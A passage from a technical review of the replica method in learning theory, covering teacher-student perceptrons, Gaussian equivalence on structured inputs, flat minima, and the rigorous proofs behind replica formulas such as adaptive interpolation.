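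If two weight vectors differ in $k$ signs, their weighted sums on a random input differ by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/d}$, so they give the input different labels with a probability of that order. The chance that they agree on all $\alpha d$ examples is therefore about $e^{-c\sqrt{kd}}$. The number of vectors at that distance grows only as $e^{k\ln(d/k)}$, up to smaller terms in the exponent, so for $k$ much smaller than $d$ the expected number that agree with a given vector on every example is very small.

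Turning this into a theorem about typical solutions is harder, because $Z$ fluctuates strongly from dataset to dataset. Gong and Li made the number of examples random, with a Poisson distribution. If the examples are grouped by the set of weight vectors they exclude, the group sizes are then independent. Using a standard inequality for such variables, Gong and Li bounded the fraction of non-isolated solutions without controlling $Z$. The rare dense clusters that algorithms find are compatible with the theorem, because their members make up an exponentially small share of all solutions.

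### Teachers larger than their students

Between a perfectly learnable rule and random labels lie rules that the student can represent only in part. Sporre, in *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, gave the teacher more inputs than the student can see. The hidden part of the teacher's weighted sum is a sum of many independent terms, so to the student it is Gaussian noise. If the student sees a fraction $\gamma^2$ of the teacher's inputs, the noise variance relative to the visible part is $(1-\gamma^2)/\gamma^2$, and the error is

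$$\varepsilon=\frac{\arccos(\gamma m)}{\pi}.$$

A student that sees 98% of the inputs ($\gamma=0.99$) has an error rate of at least 4.5%, even if all its weights are correct. At $\gamma=0$ the problem becomes the storage problem.

A little of this noise changes how a student with ±1 weights learns. With $\gamma=1$, the error jumps to zero. For any smaller $\gamma$, perfect alignment is no longer a solution at finite $\alpha$, and any remaining jump leads to a good but suboptimal student. In the high-temperature limit, the jump disappears when the student misses more than about 7% of the teacher's inputs. In the one-step calculation at zero temperature, missing 1% is enough to remove the jump.

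Symmetry breaking also changes how quickly the student improves. In the symmetric formula, the excess error over the floor shrinks as $\ln\alpha/\alpha$, but the entropy always becomes negative at some finite $\alpha$. With one step of breaking, the excess shrinks as $(\ln\alpha/\alpha)^2$. For nearly random labels ($\gamma=0.05$), Sporre recovered the capacity of 0.83. Without noise, he found that the poorly generalising state persists until 1.67 examples per weight if the student may make training errors, whereas the symmetric state ends at 1.49.

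Missing hidden units have a milder effect than missing inputs. Sporre studied tree-shaped committee machines in which the teacher has more hidden units than the student. If the student's units see all of their inputs, the calculation with one-step replica symmetry breaking predicts a jump to the best possible student at a finite number of examples, however many units are missing. The replica-symmetric calculation does not predict this jump at positive temperature, and at zero temperature it gives no limit on how many examples the student can fit.

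### Flat minima and generalisation

A student that minimises a loss can end up in many different minima, and practitioners often expect the flatter ones to generalise better. Annesi and colleagues tested this expectation on a tree committee with many hidden units, for which the replica method gives both the error and the curvature. The hidden units have an S-shaped activation function, and the student minimises squared loss with weight decay. In the regression version, the teacher outputs a real number. In the classification version, the teacher outputs only the sign, but the student fits this ±1 label with a real-valued output, so student and teacher no longer match.

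Regression is replica symmetric for every $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ studied, even though the loss is not convex. Its behaviour resembles ridge regression, and with weak enough weight decay the error drops close to zero above one example per weight. Classification is replica symmetric with few examples. With weak weight decay, increasing $\alpha$ leads first to full symmetry breaking and then to a recovery phase, in which a single minimum close to the teacher dominates and the error falls sharply. At the start of the recovery phase, the error changes discontinuously for $\lambda=0.001$ and smoothly for larger $\lambda$. Annesi and colleagues used one-step symmetry breaking formulas in the broken phase, after checking that further steps change the results only slightly.

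To measure flatness, they calculated the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, without the weight-decay term. A large eigenvalue means that the loss rises steeply in some direction. They compared the largest eigenvalue, the average and the smallest with the generalisation error as the number of examples changed:

| Task and phase | Do flatter minima have lower error? |
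|---|---|
| Regression, $\alpha<1$ | Yes, by all three measures |
| Regression, $\alpha>1$ | Yes for the largest and average eigenvalue, reversed for the smallest |
| Classification, few examples | Yes, by all three measures |
| Classification, broken phase | Essentially no relation |
| Classification, recovery phase | Unreliable, in some cases reversed |

In the broken phase, the smallest eigenvalue stays at exactly $-\lambda$. Weight decay adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue, so the full loss has directions with no curvature. These minima are marginal, meaning only just stable.

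Gradient descent on networks with 2,000 weights and 20 hidden units, averaged over 20 runs, matched the predicted errors and flatness measures. The distribution of eigenvalues deviated slightly from the prediction in the broken phase, which Annesi and colleagues attribute to the very slow dynamics in such landscapes. In the recovery phase, the simulations also produced 20 eigenvalues below the rest, one per hidden unit, with eigenvectors closely aligned with the teacher. The theory cannot predict these because they are a vanishing fraction of a large matrix's eigenvalues.

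Annesi and colleagues varied the size of the dataset, which changes the whole loss landscape. Practitioners usually train several networks on one dataset and ask whether the flatter minimum generalises better. A relation that holds across dataset sizes need not hold between two minima of the same loss, and Annesi and colleagues left that case to future work.

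## Inputs with structure

The calculations so far assumed inputs with independent components. In photographs, neighbouring pixels have similar values, and almost no random setting of the pixels looks like a photograph. But the inputs enter the replica calculation only through the joint distribution of the weighted sums that the teacher and the $s$ students compute on one random input.

If the input components are independent with mean zero and variance one, and the weights are spread over many components, each weighted sum adds up many small terms. By the central limit theorem, the sums are then jointly Gaussian whatever the distribution of a single component, so ±1 inputs can replace Gaussian ones. If only a few weights are non-zero, the sums need not be Gaussian. For example, with ±1 inputs, a teacher with two non-zero weights of equal size has a weighted sum with only three possible values.

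Correlated Gaussian inputs also give jointly Gaussian weighted sums. If the inputs have covariance matrix $\Omega$, the sums of two students with weights $w_a$ and $w_b$ have covariance $w_a^{\top}\Omega\,w_b/d$, which replaces the overlap. The energetic term keeps its form, and the entropic term measures how many sets of students have given values of this new overlap.

### Correlated features

In *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) proved formulas for the error of a student that minimises a convex loss in a Gaussian covariate model. Each example in this model consists of two correlated Gaussian vectors. The teacher computes the label from the first, and the student sees only the second. Any part of the teacher's weighted sum that the student's features cannot predict acts as Gaussian label noise.

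For squared loss with weight decay $\lambda$, and a linear teacher that sees the same features as the student, the equations have a simple reading. Let $\omega_i$ be the variance of the inputs along the $i$-th eigenvector of $\Omega$, and let the teacher's weights have an average square of one along every eigenvector. On average, the student recovers a fraction $c_i$ of the teacher's weight in that direction, and its squared error on the noiseless output is $E$:

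$$c_i=\frac{\omega_i}{\omega_i+\omega_0},\qquad E=\frac{\frac1d\sum_i\omega_i(1-c_i)^2+A\Delta}{1-A},\qquad A=\frac{1}{\alpha d}\sum_i c_i^2 .$$

The student recovers half of the teacher's weight in a direction of variance $\omega_0$, and $\omega_0$ falls as the number of examples grows. With few examples and vanishing weight decay, $\omega_0$ is the value at which the average of the $c_i$ equals $\alpha$.

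Suppose there are 0.5 examples per weight and no label noise. If all input directions have variance 1, the error is 0.50. If half of them have variance 1.8 and the other half 0.2, the teacher's output has the same variance but the error falls to 0.30, because the student recovers 75% of the teacher's weights in the strong directions and 25% in the weak ones. Structure can also increase the error, depending on which directions the teacher uses. At the same output variance, a teacher that uses only the strong directions gives an error of 0.17, while one that uses only the weak directions gives 1.5, which is worse than always predicting zero.

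### Inputs built from a few latent variables

Correlations alone do not capture the idea that images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. The hidden manifold model represents this with $D$ independent Gaussian latent variables $c$. The teacher labels $c$, while the student sees $d$ nonlinear functions of it,

$$y=f\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot c}{\sqrt D}\right),\qquad x_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{f_i\cdot c}{\sqrt D}\right),$$

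where $\theta$ is the teacher's weight vector and the vectors $f_i$ are fixed. All inputs lie on a $D$-dimensional surface in $d$-dimensional space. The same formulas describe the random-feature model, with $c$ as the actual input and the $x_i$ as the fixed random units.

Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model*, calculated the student's error with replicas for any convex loss. Their central step is Gaussian equivalence, which replaces every nonlinear feature with a linear one plus noise:

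$$x_i\;\to\;\kappa_0+\kappa_1\frac{f_i\cdot c}{\sqrt D}+\kappa_\star z_i ,$$

$$\kappa_0=\mathbb E\,\sigma(z),\qquad \kappa_1=\mathbb E\,z\sigma(z),\qquad \kappa_\star^2=\mathbb E\,\sigma(z)^2-\kappa_0^2-\kappa_1^2 .$$

The $z_i$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The constants for three common functions are:

| Function $\sigma$ | $\kappa_0$ | $\kappa_1$ | $\kappa_\star$ | Linear share of the variance |
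|---|---|---|---|---|
| erf | 0 | 0.651 | 0.200 | 91% |
| sign | 0 | 0.798 | 0.603 | 64% |
| ReLU | 0.399 | 0.500 | 0.301 | 73% |

The remainder $x_i-\kappa_0-\kappa_1 f_i\cdot c/\sqrt D$ is a deterministic function of $c$, but it affects a student that combines the features linearly as independent noise would when $n$, $d$ and $D$ are all proportional to one another. Two randomly chosen vectors $f_i$ and $f_j$ have an overlap $r$ of order $1/\sqrt D$. The linear parts of the two features have covariance $\kappa_1^2r$, while their remainders have a covariance of order $r^2$, or $1/D$, which is too weak for the student to exploit.

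The noise term also adds $\kappa_\star^2|w|^2$ to the variance of the student's output, so large weights reduce accuracy even if the loss contains no weight decay.

Gerace and colleagues assumed that the trained weights are spread evenly enough over the features for the equivalence to hold, but did not prove the equivalence in general. With 200 latent variables, sign features and logistic loss, the calculated training loss and error agreed closely with simulations on both the original data and the Gaussian replacement.

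The remainder also puts a lower limit on the error. For erf features with ten features per latent variable, Gerace and colleagues find that the classification error levels off at 3.25% as the number of examples grows. The replacement explains this limit, because its noise terms leave about 1% of the variance of the teacher's weighted sum unpredictable, and the arccosine formula turns a correlation of $\sqrt{0.99}$ into an error of about 3.2%. Orthogonal vectors $f_i$ spread the features more evenly over the latent space, which lowers the limit to 3.1%. Orthogonal features had a lower error than random ones in all of Gerace and colleagues' calculations.

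### The error peak

We can now vary the number of student weights without changing the task, by adding features. Gerace and colleagues fixed the number of examples at three per latent variable and trained classifiers on sign features with almost no weight decay. With squared loss, the error shows double descent. As features are added, it falls, rises to a sharp peak at $d=n$, where there are as many parameters as examples, and then falls again.

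$E$ peaks at $d=n$ because the denominator in its formula goes to zero there as weight decay vanishes. In that limit every $c_i$ equals one, so $A=1$. Stronger weight decay shrinks the peak. Least squares had the same divergence at one example per weight, but only with label noise. Here the features cannot reproduce the teacher exactly, so the part of the label they cannot predict acts as noise even if the teacher makes no errors.

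With logistic loss, the peak moves to the point where a hyperplane can first separate the two classes of training examples. If there are far fewer examples than latent variables, the labels are effectively random for the student, and a hyperplane can separate the classes up to two examples per weight, the capacity of the spherical perceptron. More examples per latent variable make the data easier to separate, so the student can reach zero training loss with fewer features per example.

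The number of latent variables $D$ matters more than the number of input components $d$. If $D$ is much smaller than $d$, regularised least squares classifies well even with fewer examples than weights, as long as the number of examples $n$ is at least about as large as $D$.

### Learning curves on images

Real images come without a teacher, but Loureiro and colleagues showed that, for squared loss, every linear teacher that reproduces all the labels gives the same predicted error. The formulas depend only on the covariance matrix of the student's features, the average squared label, and the average product of the label with each feature. They estimated these from all 70,000 images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and predicted the error of students trained on small subsets.

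For classifying digits as odd or even, the predicted squared errors, including the position of the peak, matched the measured ones for raw pixels, random features and a hand-designed image transform. The method also worked on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with features from a three-layer network at several stages of training. The theory fails when the subset approaches the full dataset, because it predicts zero error for a student that can represent the teacher, whereas the error on real images levels off.

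The agreement is weaker evidence for Gaussian data than it may look. Ridge regression depends on the inputs only through their covariances, and by random matrix theory the relevant eigenvalue statistics are the same for many distributions. Loureiro and colleagues' predictions did not match the classification error of the same Fashion-MNIST students, or the results of logistic regression on CIFAR10, a set of real photographs of animals and other objects. The predictions did match for artificial CIFAR10-like images that a generative network had made from 100 Gaussian numbers, with labels from a trained network, so the theory did not fail on the real photographs because they look realistic.

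*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) tests two Gaussian approximations separately on MNIST, with the digits 3 and 6 as one class and 4 and 7 as the other. The first keeps the real images but assumes that the student's weighted sum on a new image is Gaussian, and the second replaces the images with Gaussian vectors of the same mean and covariance. Both gave clearly wrong performance estimates, and the measured weighted sums were not Gaussian. A theory that accounts for their non-Gaussian shape matched the measured distribution.

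### A bound on the generalisation gap

Ariosto, Pacelli and colleagues (2022), in *Universal mean-field upper bound for the generalization gap of deep neural networks*, applied the replica method to deep networks by treating everything below the last layer as a fixed feature map. If $d$ is the width of the last layer, the generalisation gap, meaning the test error minus the training error, is for large $n$

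$$\text{gap}\approx\frac{2d}{n}\,\varepsilon_R ,$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ is the squared error of the best possible readout for these features. The factor 2 comes from the ratio $(1+V)^2$ between test and training error for squared loss, since $V\approx d/n$ when examples are plentiful. Since $\varepsilon_R$ cannot exceed the average squared label, the gap divided by that average is at most $2d/n$. Neither the total number of weights nor the depth of the network appears in the bound.

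The derivation replaces the errors of the replicated students on a random input with Gaussian variables, a step that Ariosto and colleagues describe as rather uncontrolled. Applying the formula to trained features is a further extrapolation, because it averages over datasets at fixed features, whereas a trained network's features depend on its dataset. In some cases, the bound held for small fully trained networks only above roughly $10^4$ to $10^5$ examples, a threshold the theory does not predict.

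Ariosto and colleagues also trained three large convolutional networks (ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG-11) to output the digit in an MNIST image as a number from 0 to 9. All three satisfied the bound, but it is sometimes easy to satisfy. A network that answered 4.5 for every image would have a normalised error of 0.29. VGG-11 has 4,096 units in its last layer, so with 10,000 images the bound is 0.82. It takes about 28,000 images for the bound to drop below 0.29, compared with about 3,500 for ResNet18, which has 512 units.

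### Wide networks on real inputs

For networks about as wide as their input, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues extended their theory to Gaussian inputs with a covariance matrix $C$, provided the activation has no quadratic part. Correlated inputs $C^{1/2}\tilde x$ with independent weights are equivalent to independent inputs $\tilde x$ with correlated weights. Only the entropic term changes, and for Gaussian weights it becomes

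$$\psi(\hat q)=\frac12\,\overline{\big[\hat q\,s-\ln(1+\hat q\,s)\big]} ,$$

where the bar is the average over the eigenvalues $s$ of $C$. Directions with more variance thus have a higher signal-to-noise ratio. In their example, the optimal error was lower for correlated inputs than for independent ones. With a quadratic part, the calculation would need the denoising of a matrix without rotational symmetry, which remains an open problem.

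Barbier, Camilli and colleagues then tested the theory on MNIST images shrunk to 12 by 12 pixels, so $d=144$, with 72 hidden units and $\tanh(2x)$ as the activation. The training set had 60,000 images, or about $2.9d^2$. The optimal errors matched the prediction for Gaussian inputs with the same covariance, except when there were few examples. They attribute the mismatch to a few very large eigenvalues of the images' covariance matrix, which the theory leaves out because it uses only the overall distribution of eigenvalues.

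A random teacher network generated the labels in this test, so the experiment supports the Gaussian treatment of real inputs but not of real labels. All the failures on MNIST and CIFAR10 described above involved real labels. The random teacher's output is a sum over 72 hidden units, which helps make it nearly Gaussian, whereas a digit's class does not come from such a sum.

### A counterexample with Gaussian inputs

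Gaussian equivalence can fail even if the original inputs are independent Gaussians. Mathematicians have proved that it holds for random features when $n$, $d$ and $D$ are proportional, and for ridge regression on some larger feature sets. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies random features with $n$ and $d$ proportional to $D^2$ instead. As in the wide networks, the student can then learn the quadratic part of the target, which depends on about $D^2/2$ products of input components. Gaussian equivalence treats these products as Gaussian variables.

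Wen and colleagues compared two targets for which the equivalence gives identical predictions. One was a random polynomial in all the components of the input. The other depended only on the second and third Hermite polynomials of $g$, the input's component along a single direction. In simulations with $D=50$, the equivalence was accurate for the random polynomial with every loss they tried. For the single-direction target, it was accurate only when both the training loss and the test loss were squared errors. Either training with the hinge loss, which penalises small margins, or counting classification errors in the test made it inaccurate.

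The cause is the distribution of the student's output. A random quadratic polynomial sums many products, so its output is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem. For a single direction, however, the output contains a multiple of $(g^2-1)/\sqrt2$, which has the mean and variance of a standard Gaussian but is positive only 32% of the time instead of half. Squared error depends only on means and covariances, so this difference does not affect it, but the number of wrong signs can change.

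The solution is to keep the non-Gaussian component exactly and replace only the rest with Gaussian variables. Wen and colleagues proved that this conditional equivalence gives the correct training and test errors for a large class of targets and losses. The calculation stays tractable because this adds only a few one-dimensional variables to a Gaussian problem.

*Learning from higher-order statistics, efficiently* (2023) reports that when $n$ grows as the square of the input dimension, the equivalence fails for inputs from the spiked Wishart model, in which the covariance has one special direction, but still holds for the hidden manifold model.

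### Teachers that generate the inputs

In a last variant the data have no labels, and the inputs themselves carry the information about the teacher. The teacher is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with a visible and a hidden layer that assigns a probability to every combination of unit values. With $d$ visible units $x_i=\pm1$ and a single hidden unit $h=\pm1$, the probability is

$$P(x,h)\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{\beta\,h\;w^*\!\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

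The student receives $n$ visible vectors drawn from this distribution and has to infer $w^*$. It doesn't receive the hidden units, which are like labels. Each example is only slightly biased towards $w^*$ or $-w^*$. With $\beta=1$, ±1 weights and 1,000 visible units, each component agrees with $h\,w^*_i$ about 51.6% of the time.

For ±1 weights and a matched student, the replica equations are

$$q=\int Dz\,\tanh\!\big(\sqrt{\hat q}\,z+\hat q\big),\qquad \hat q=\alpha\beta^2\int Dz\,\tanh\!\big(\beta\sqrt q\,z+\beta^2q\big).$$

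The first is the equation for the weights of the binary perceptron. The second describes how well the student can guess the hidden unit of an example. When $q$ is small, the two equations combine to $q\approx\alpha\beta^4q$, so the student learns nothing until $\alpha$ exceeds $1/\beta^4$. That is one example per weight at $\beta=1$ and 16 at $\beta=0.5$. As with the symmetric door, the delay comes from a symmetry, since $w^*$ and $-w^*$ generate the same data.

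With several hidden units, the student has one weight vector for each. The posterior then contains a new factor for each example, because the normaliser of the teacher's distribution depends on the weights. This factor penalises student units that align with one another. If the teacher's weight vectors are uncorrelated, the student's overlap with them does not depend on how many hidden units either network has, as long as these numbers stay fixed while $d$ grows. If the teacher's vectors are correlated, learning starts with fewer examples, and with fewer still when the teacher has more hidden units.

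If the student assumes too high a value of $\beta$, it attributes too much of the random variation in the data to the hidden units and cannot recover the teacher's weights even from a relatively large dataset.

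## The assumptions and what has been proved

Nearly every formula so far came from a replica calculation, several steps of which are not mathematically justified. For some models, mathematicians have proved the final formula by another method, which confirms the result but does not justify the steps. For the other models, our trust in the formula depends on every step, so we need to know how each one could fail.

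### Continuing from whole $s$

The calculation gives $\mathbb E Z^s$ for $s=1,2,3,\dots$ and then uses its slope at $s=0$. As the example of $\sin(\pi s)$ showed, the values at whole numbers need not determine that slope. Carlson's theorem, a result from complex analysis, rules out such examples among functions that grow slowly enough. Let $f(s)$ be analytic for complex $s$ with positive real part and continuous up to the imaginary axis. Suppose it grows at most exponentially overall, and no faster than $e^{c|s|}$ with $c<\pi$ along the imaginary axis. If $f$ is zero at $s=0,1,2,\dots$, then it is zero everywhere. The sine narrowly fails the growth condition, because it grows as $e^{\pi|s|}$ along the imaginary axis.

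In the noiseless binary perceptron, $Z$ lies between 1 and $2^d$. For imaginary $s$, $Z^s$ has absolute value one, so $\mathbb E Z^s$ stays bounded along the imaginary axis. In other directions it grows at most exponentially. Carlson's theorem therefore applies, and only one function with such growth takes these values at whole-number $s$. The same holds for other matched single-layer models, because $Z$ is at most one for discrete labels and at most $(2\pi\Delta)^{-n/2}$ for labels with Gaussian noise.

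At any fixed $d$, then, the whole-number moments do determine $\mathbb E\ln Z$. But the replica calculation never finds these moments at fixed $d$. It finds only their exponential growth rate for large $d$,

$$S^\star(s)=\lim_{d\to\infty}\frac1d\ln\mathbb E Z^s ,$$

and this limit can lose the smoothness that Carlson's theorem requires.

### Exchanging the two limits

For each $d$, the function $\frac1d\ln\mathbb E Z^s$ is convex in $s$, equals zero at $s=0$, and has slope $\frac1d\mathbb E\ln Z$ there. If these functions converge on an interval around zero and their limit is differentiable at zero, then by a standard property of convex functions the slopes converge too, which would justify exchanging the limits. But the calculation gives $S^\star$ only at integer $s$, and the limit can have a kink between 0 and 1.

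The binary perceptron has such a kink at 1.3 examples per weight. At $s=1$, the growth rate is the annealed value, 0.046, and it comes from students that generalise poorly. If we follow this solution down to small $s$ with the replica-symmetric formula, its rate approaches $-0.022\,s$. The teacher alone contributes a rate of zero at every $s$. The two rates cross at some $s$ between 0 and 1, and the teacher's rate is larger below that point. Continuing only the solution that dominates at $s=1$ would give a free entropy of −0.022 instead of the correct value, zero.

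Convexity also limits what can be proved from the whole-number moments. The ratio $S^\star(s)/s$ is at least the free entropy $\phi$ and never decreases as $s$ grows, so each moment gives an upper bound on $\phi$, and the tightest of these is the annealed bound at $s=1$.

No general theorem justifies the analytic continuation or the exchange of limits, and recent papers still use both as heuristics. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) uses replicas to calculate a storage capacity, computing the moments for whole-number $s$ and extending them to $s=0$. It calls the method "inherently non-rigorous". *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* takes the large-$d$ limit first and states that the equality holds only in the sense of analytic continuation.

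### Concentration of the overlaps

The saddle-point method replaces random overlaps with fixed numbers, which is wrong if a typical student's overlap can take several values. With the symmetric door, a student drawn from the posterior is equally likely to have overlap $+q$ or $-q$ with the teacher, so the average overlap is zero and describes neither case.

The sign ambiguity can be resolved by also giving the student a noisy observation $\sqrt\epsilon\,w_i^*+z_i$ of every teacher weight, where $z_i$ is standard Gaussian noise. With a million ±1 weights, $\epsilon=10^{-4}$ and $q=0.5$, these observations make the correct overall sign about $e^{100}$ times as likely as the wrong one. They change the free entropy per weight by at most $\epsilon/2$, or 0.00005.

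The same device makes the overlap concentrate in general. For a matched student, the overlap rises with $\epsilon$ at the rate

$$\frac{dq}{d\epsilon}=\frac1d\sum_{i,j}\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Cov}(w_i,w_j)^2\big],$$

where the covariance is over the posterior. Since $q$ cannot exceed $\rho$, the average of this rate over an interval of strengths of length $\eta$ is at most $\rho/\eta$. The mean squared covariance of two weights is then at most $\rho/(\eta d)$, which vanishes for large $d$. The weights fluctuate almost independently around their posterior averages, and the overlap of two students, an average over $d$ weights, hardly varies. A separate argument excludes variation between datasets, using the fact that $\frac1d\ln Z$ is nearly the same for all of them. The Nishimori identity then extends the result to the overlap with the teacher.

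The argument holds for most, but not all, strengths in the interval, and only for very large $d$. Barbier and colleagues let the strengths range from $\frac12d^{-1/16}$ to $d^{-1/16}$. For 1,000 weights, the range is 0.32 to 0.65, which is a lot of extra information. The upper end falls below 0.02 only when $d$ exceeds about $10^{27}$. The evidence for good agreement at practical sizes therefore comes from simulations.

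### Replica symmetry

For a matched student, replica symmetry follows from concentration of the overlap, except at a first-order transition, where two values of the overlap can give the same free entropy. The formula of Barbier and colleagues relies on the Nishimori identity, so it does not generally hold for other students.

The proofs for mismatched students cover convex losses. The assumption fails for the binary perceptron with random labels. A full proof of that model's true capacity was completed in July 2026 with the help of AI systems.

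### Choosing the stationary point

The replica calculation leaves a function $F(q,\hat q)$ to "extremise". In the linear example with $\alpha=1$ and $\Delta=0.5$, the solution is $q=0.5$, $\hat q=1$. This point is a minimum when we vary either variable with the other fixed, but it is a saddle of the two-variable function. If we first minimise over $\hat q$ for each $q$, the resulting function of $q$ has a maximum there. A search for the highest or lowest value of $F$ over both variables would miss this point.

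When there are several stationary points, the order of optimisation determines which one is selected. For matched single-layer models, Barbier and colleagues prove that minimising over one variable and then maximising over the other gives the same value whichever variable is minimised first. This value is the largest $F$ among all solutions of the fixed-point equations.

### Adaptive interpolation

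The proof of the single-layer formula uses adaptive interpolation, not replicas. *The adaptive interpolation method* (Barbier and Macris, 2017) introduced the technique for simpler inference problems, and Barbier and colleagues extended it to nonlinear outputs. The method continuously deforms the learning problem into the replica formula's two problems of guessing a single number, and tracks the free entropy along the way.

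Let $t$ run from 0 to 1. At time $t$, the student receives two kinds of data:

$$y^\mu\sim P_{\rm out}\!\left(\cdot\,\Big|\,\sqrt{1-t}\;\frac{w^*\!\cdot x^\mu}{\sqrt d}+\sqrt{R(t)}\;V^\mu+\sqrt{\rho t-R(t)}\;\xi^\mu\right),\qquad Y_i=\sqrt{\hat R(t)}\;w_i^*+z_i .$$

Here $V^\mu$, $\xi^\mu$ and $z_i$ are standard Gaussian numbers, and the student knows only $V^\mu$. The strengths are

$$R(t)=\int_0^t q(v)\,dv,\qquad \hat R(t)=\int_0^t\hat q(v)\,dv ,$$

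and we may choose the functions $q(t)$ and $\hat q(t)$ freely.

At $t=0$, the labels are the original ones and the observations $Y_i$ are pure noise. At $t=1$, the labels no longer depend on the inputs. Each weight has its own noisy observation, and each label depends on its own unknown number $\xi^\mu$. The free entropy at $t=1$ is therefore $\psi(\hat R(1))+\alpha\Psi(R(1))$. These are two of the three terms in the replica formula.

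Differentiating the free entropy with respect to $t$ and integrating back gives, for large $d$,

$$\phi=\psi(\hat R(1))+\alpha\Psi(R(1))-\frac12\int_0^1 q(t)\,\hat q(t)\,dt+\frac12\int_0^1\mathbb E\big[(A_t-\hat q(t))\,(Q_t-q(t))\big]\,dt .$$

$Q_t$ is the overlap between the teacher and a student drawn from the posterior at time $t$. $A_t$ is the average over examples of the product of two slopes of the label's log-probability, one at the student's weighted sum and one at the teacher's.

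We only need to show that the last integral vanishes. If we choose $q(t)$ to be the average of $Q_t$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the integrand by the typical size of $A_t-\hat q(t)$, which stays finite, times the typical fluctuation of the overlap. Adding a tiny amount of side information at the start of the path guarantees that the overlap concentrates, so this fluctuation vanishes.

This choice gives a differential equation for $R(t)$, because the average of $Q_t$ depends on the data at time $t$, which depend on $q$ at all earlier times. Standard theorems guarantee that the equation has a unique solution. Older interpolation methods increased the strengths linearly in $t$, which leaves no freedom to cancel the last integral.

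Two choices of $\hat q(t)$ now trap the free entropy between equal bounds:

- **Lower bound.** Keep $\hat q(t)=r$ constant. The formula becomes $\phi=F(R(1),r)$, which is at least the minimum of $F(q,r)$ over $q$. This holds for every $r$, so $\phi\ge\sup_r\inf_qF(q,r)$.
- **Upper bound.** Set $\hat q(t)=2\alpha\Psi'(q(t))$. Because $\psi$ and $\Psi$ are convex, $\phi$ is at most the average of $F(q(t),\hat q(t))$ over $t$. This choice of $\hat q(t)$ makes the derivative of $F$ with respect to $q$ vanish, and $F$ is convex in $q$, so $q(t)$ is the minimiser at every $t$. Hence $\phi\le\sup_r\inf_qF(q,r)$.

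In the linear example, with $q(t)=0.5$ and $\hat q(t)=1$, the labels at time $t$ supply a signal-to-noise ratio of $1-t$ per weight and the direct observations supply $t$. The total is always 1, so the student's overlap stays at 0.5. The free entropy rises by $\frac12q\hat q=0.25$ along the path, which is why the replica formula subtracts this term.

### What the single-layer theorem covers

Barbier and colleagues prove the formula for the averaged free entropy, with $n/d$ fixed and $d\to\infty$, under these conditions:

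- The student is matched.
- The prior has a finite third moment and allows at least two values.
- The input components are independent, with mean zero, variance one and bounded third moments.
- The output function is continuous except on a negligible set, and the outputs have slightly more than a finite second moment.
- The labels are discrete or contain some Gaussian noise, however little.

The conditions cover the perceptron with ±1, Gaussian or sparse weights. They exclude noiseless real-valued outputs such as $|z|$, because the free entropy generally diverges without noise. We have to treat these cases as the limit of small noise. The result for the overlap requires a prior with finite moments of every order. If flipping the sign of the teacher's weights leaves the output unchanged, the result concerns only the absolute value of the overlap.

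The theorem establishes the formula but not the numerical values computed from it. Barbier and colleagues evaluated the integrals carefully with ordinary numerical methods, but without rigorous bounds on the error, so the theorem does not settle whether 1.245 or 1.249 is the better value for the binary perceptron's threshold.

### Committee machines and one unproved inequality

For a committee machine with a fixed number $K$ of hidden units, the same interpolation works with $K\times K$ matrices in place of $q$ and $\hat q$. Aubin and colleagues prove the replica formula this way for bounded weights, smooth bounded output functions and Gaussian inputs. Approximation arguments extend the proof to Gaussian weights and sign units.

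One step remains unproved. The overlap concentrates on average over the initial strengths $\epsilon$ of the side information, but the proof requires this at every later time $t$, after the differential equation has carried each starting point to a new value. If the flow compressed volume, it could carry most starting points into a small region where the overlap still fluctuates. The flow does not compress volume if the divergence of the equation's right-hand side, a sum of partial derivatives, is never negative.

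With one hidden unit, no derivative in the sum is negative, since extra information about the weights or the weighted sums cannot lower the student's average overlap. With several units, the sum runs over the entries of the overlap matrix. Aubin and colleagues prove the inequality for the part that describes extra information about the weights. They assume it for the part that describes extra information about the weighted sums, and both the upper and lower bounds depend on this assumption.

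The theorem applies when $K$ stays fixed as $d$ grows. The specialisation threshold of 7.65 examples per weight comes from taking $K$ to infinity in the formula after the limit in $d$. The proof does not easily generalise to a student whose width differs from the teacher's. *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks* (2025) adapts the argument to teachers that read sequences, including stacks of attention layers without the fully connected layers that usually come between them.

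### Networks about as wide as their input

When the width grows in proportion to $d$, the overlap matrix grows too and the committee-machine proof no longer applies. Only the quadratic network has a full proof, because its label is a linear measurement of one matrix $S$. *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing* combines three ingredients:

1. The measurement involves the matrix $xx^\top-I$, whose entries depend on one another. A central limit theorem allows the proof to replace it with a symmetric matrix of independent Gaussian numbers. The replacement works for every $S$ with bounded eigenvalues, since no single direction then dominates the measurement.
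2. Adaptive interpolation reduces the Gaussian problem to estimating $S$ from a noisy copy.
3. Earlier results on random matrices solve that estimation problem.

The proof leaves out the case in which the width equals $d$, for lack of an inequality that controls fluctuations there.

For other activations, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues assume that when the teacher and any fixed number of students drawn from the posterior receive the same new input, their outputs are jointly Gaussian for large $d$. They also assume that each output has the same variance and every pair has the same covariance. In the perceptron, the weighted sums are Gaussian because the inputs are, but here each output is a sum of nonlinear functions, so the assumption requires something like a central limit theorem for trained weights.

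They tested it on a network with 300 inputs, 150 ReLU units and Gaussian readouts. The training set had 270,000 examples, or six per hidden weight, with noise variance 0.1. For 50,000 new inputs, they plotted the teacher's output and the part of a sampled student's output that is uncorrelated with the teacher's. Both distributions matched the predicted Gaussian curves.

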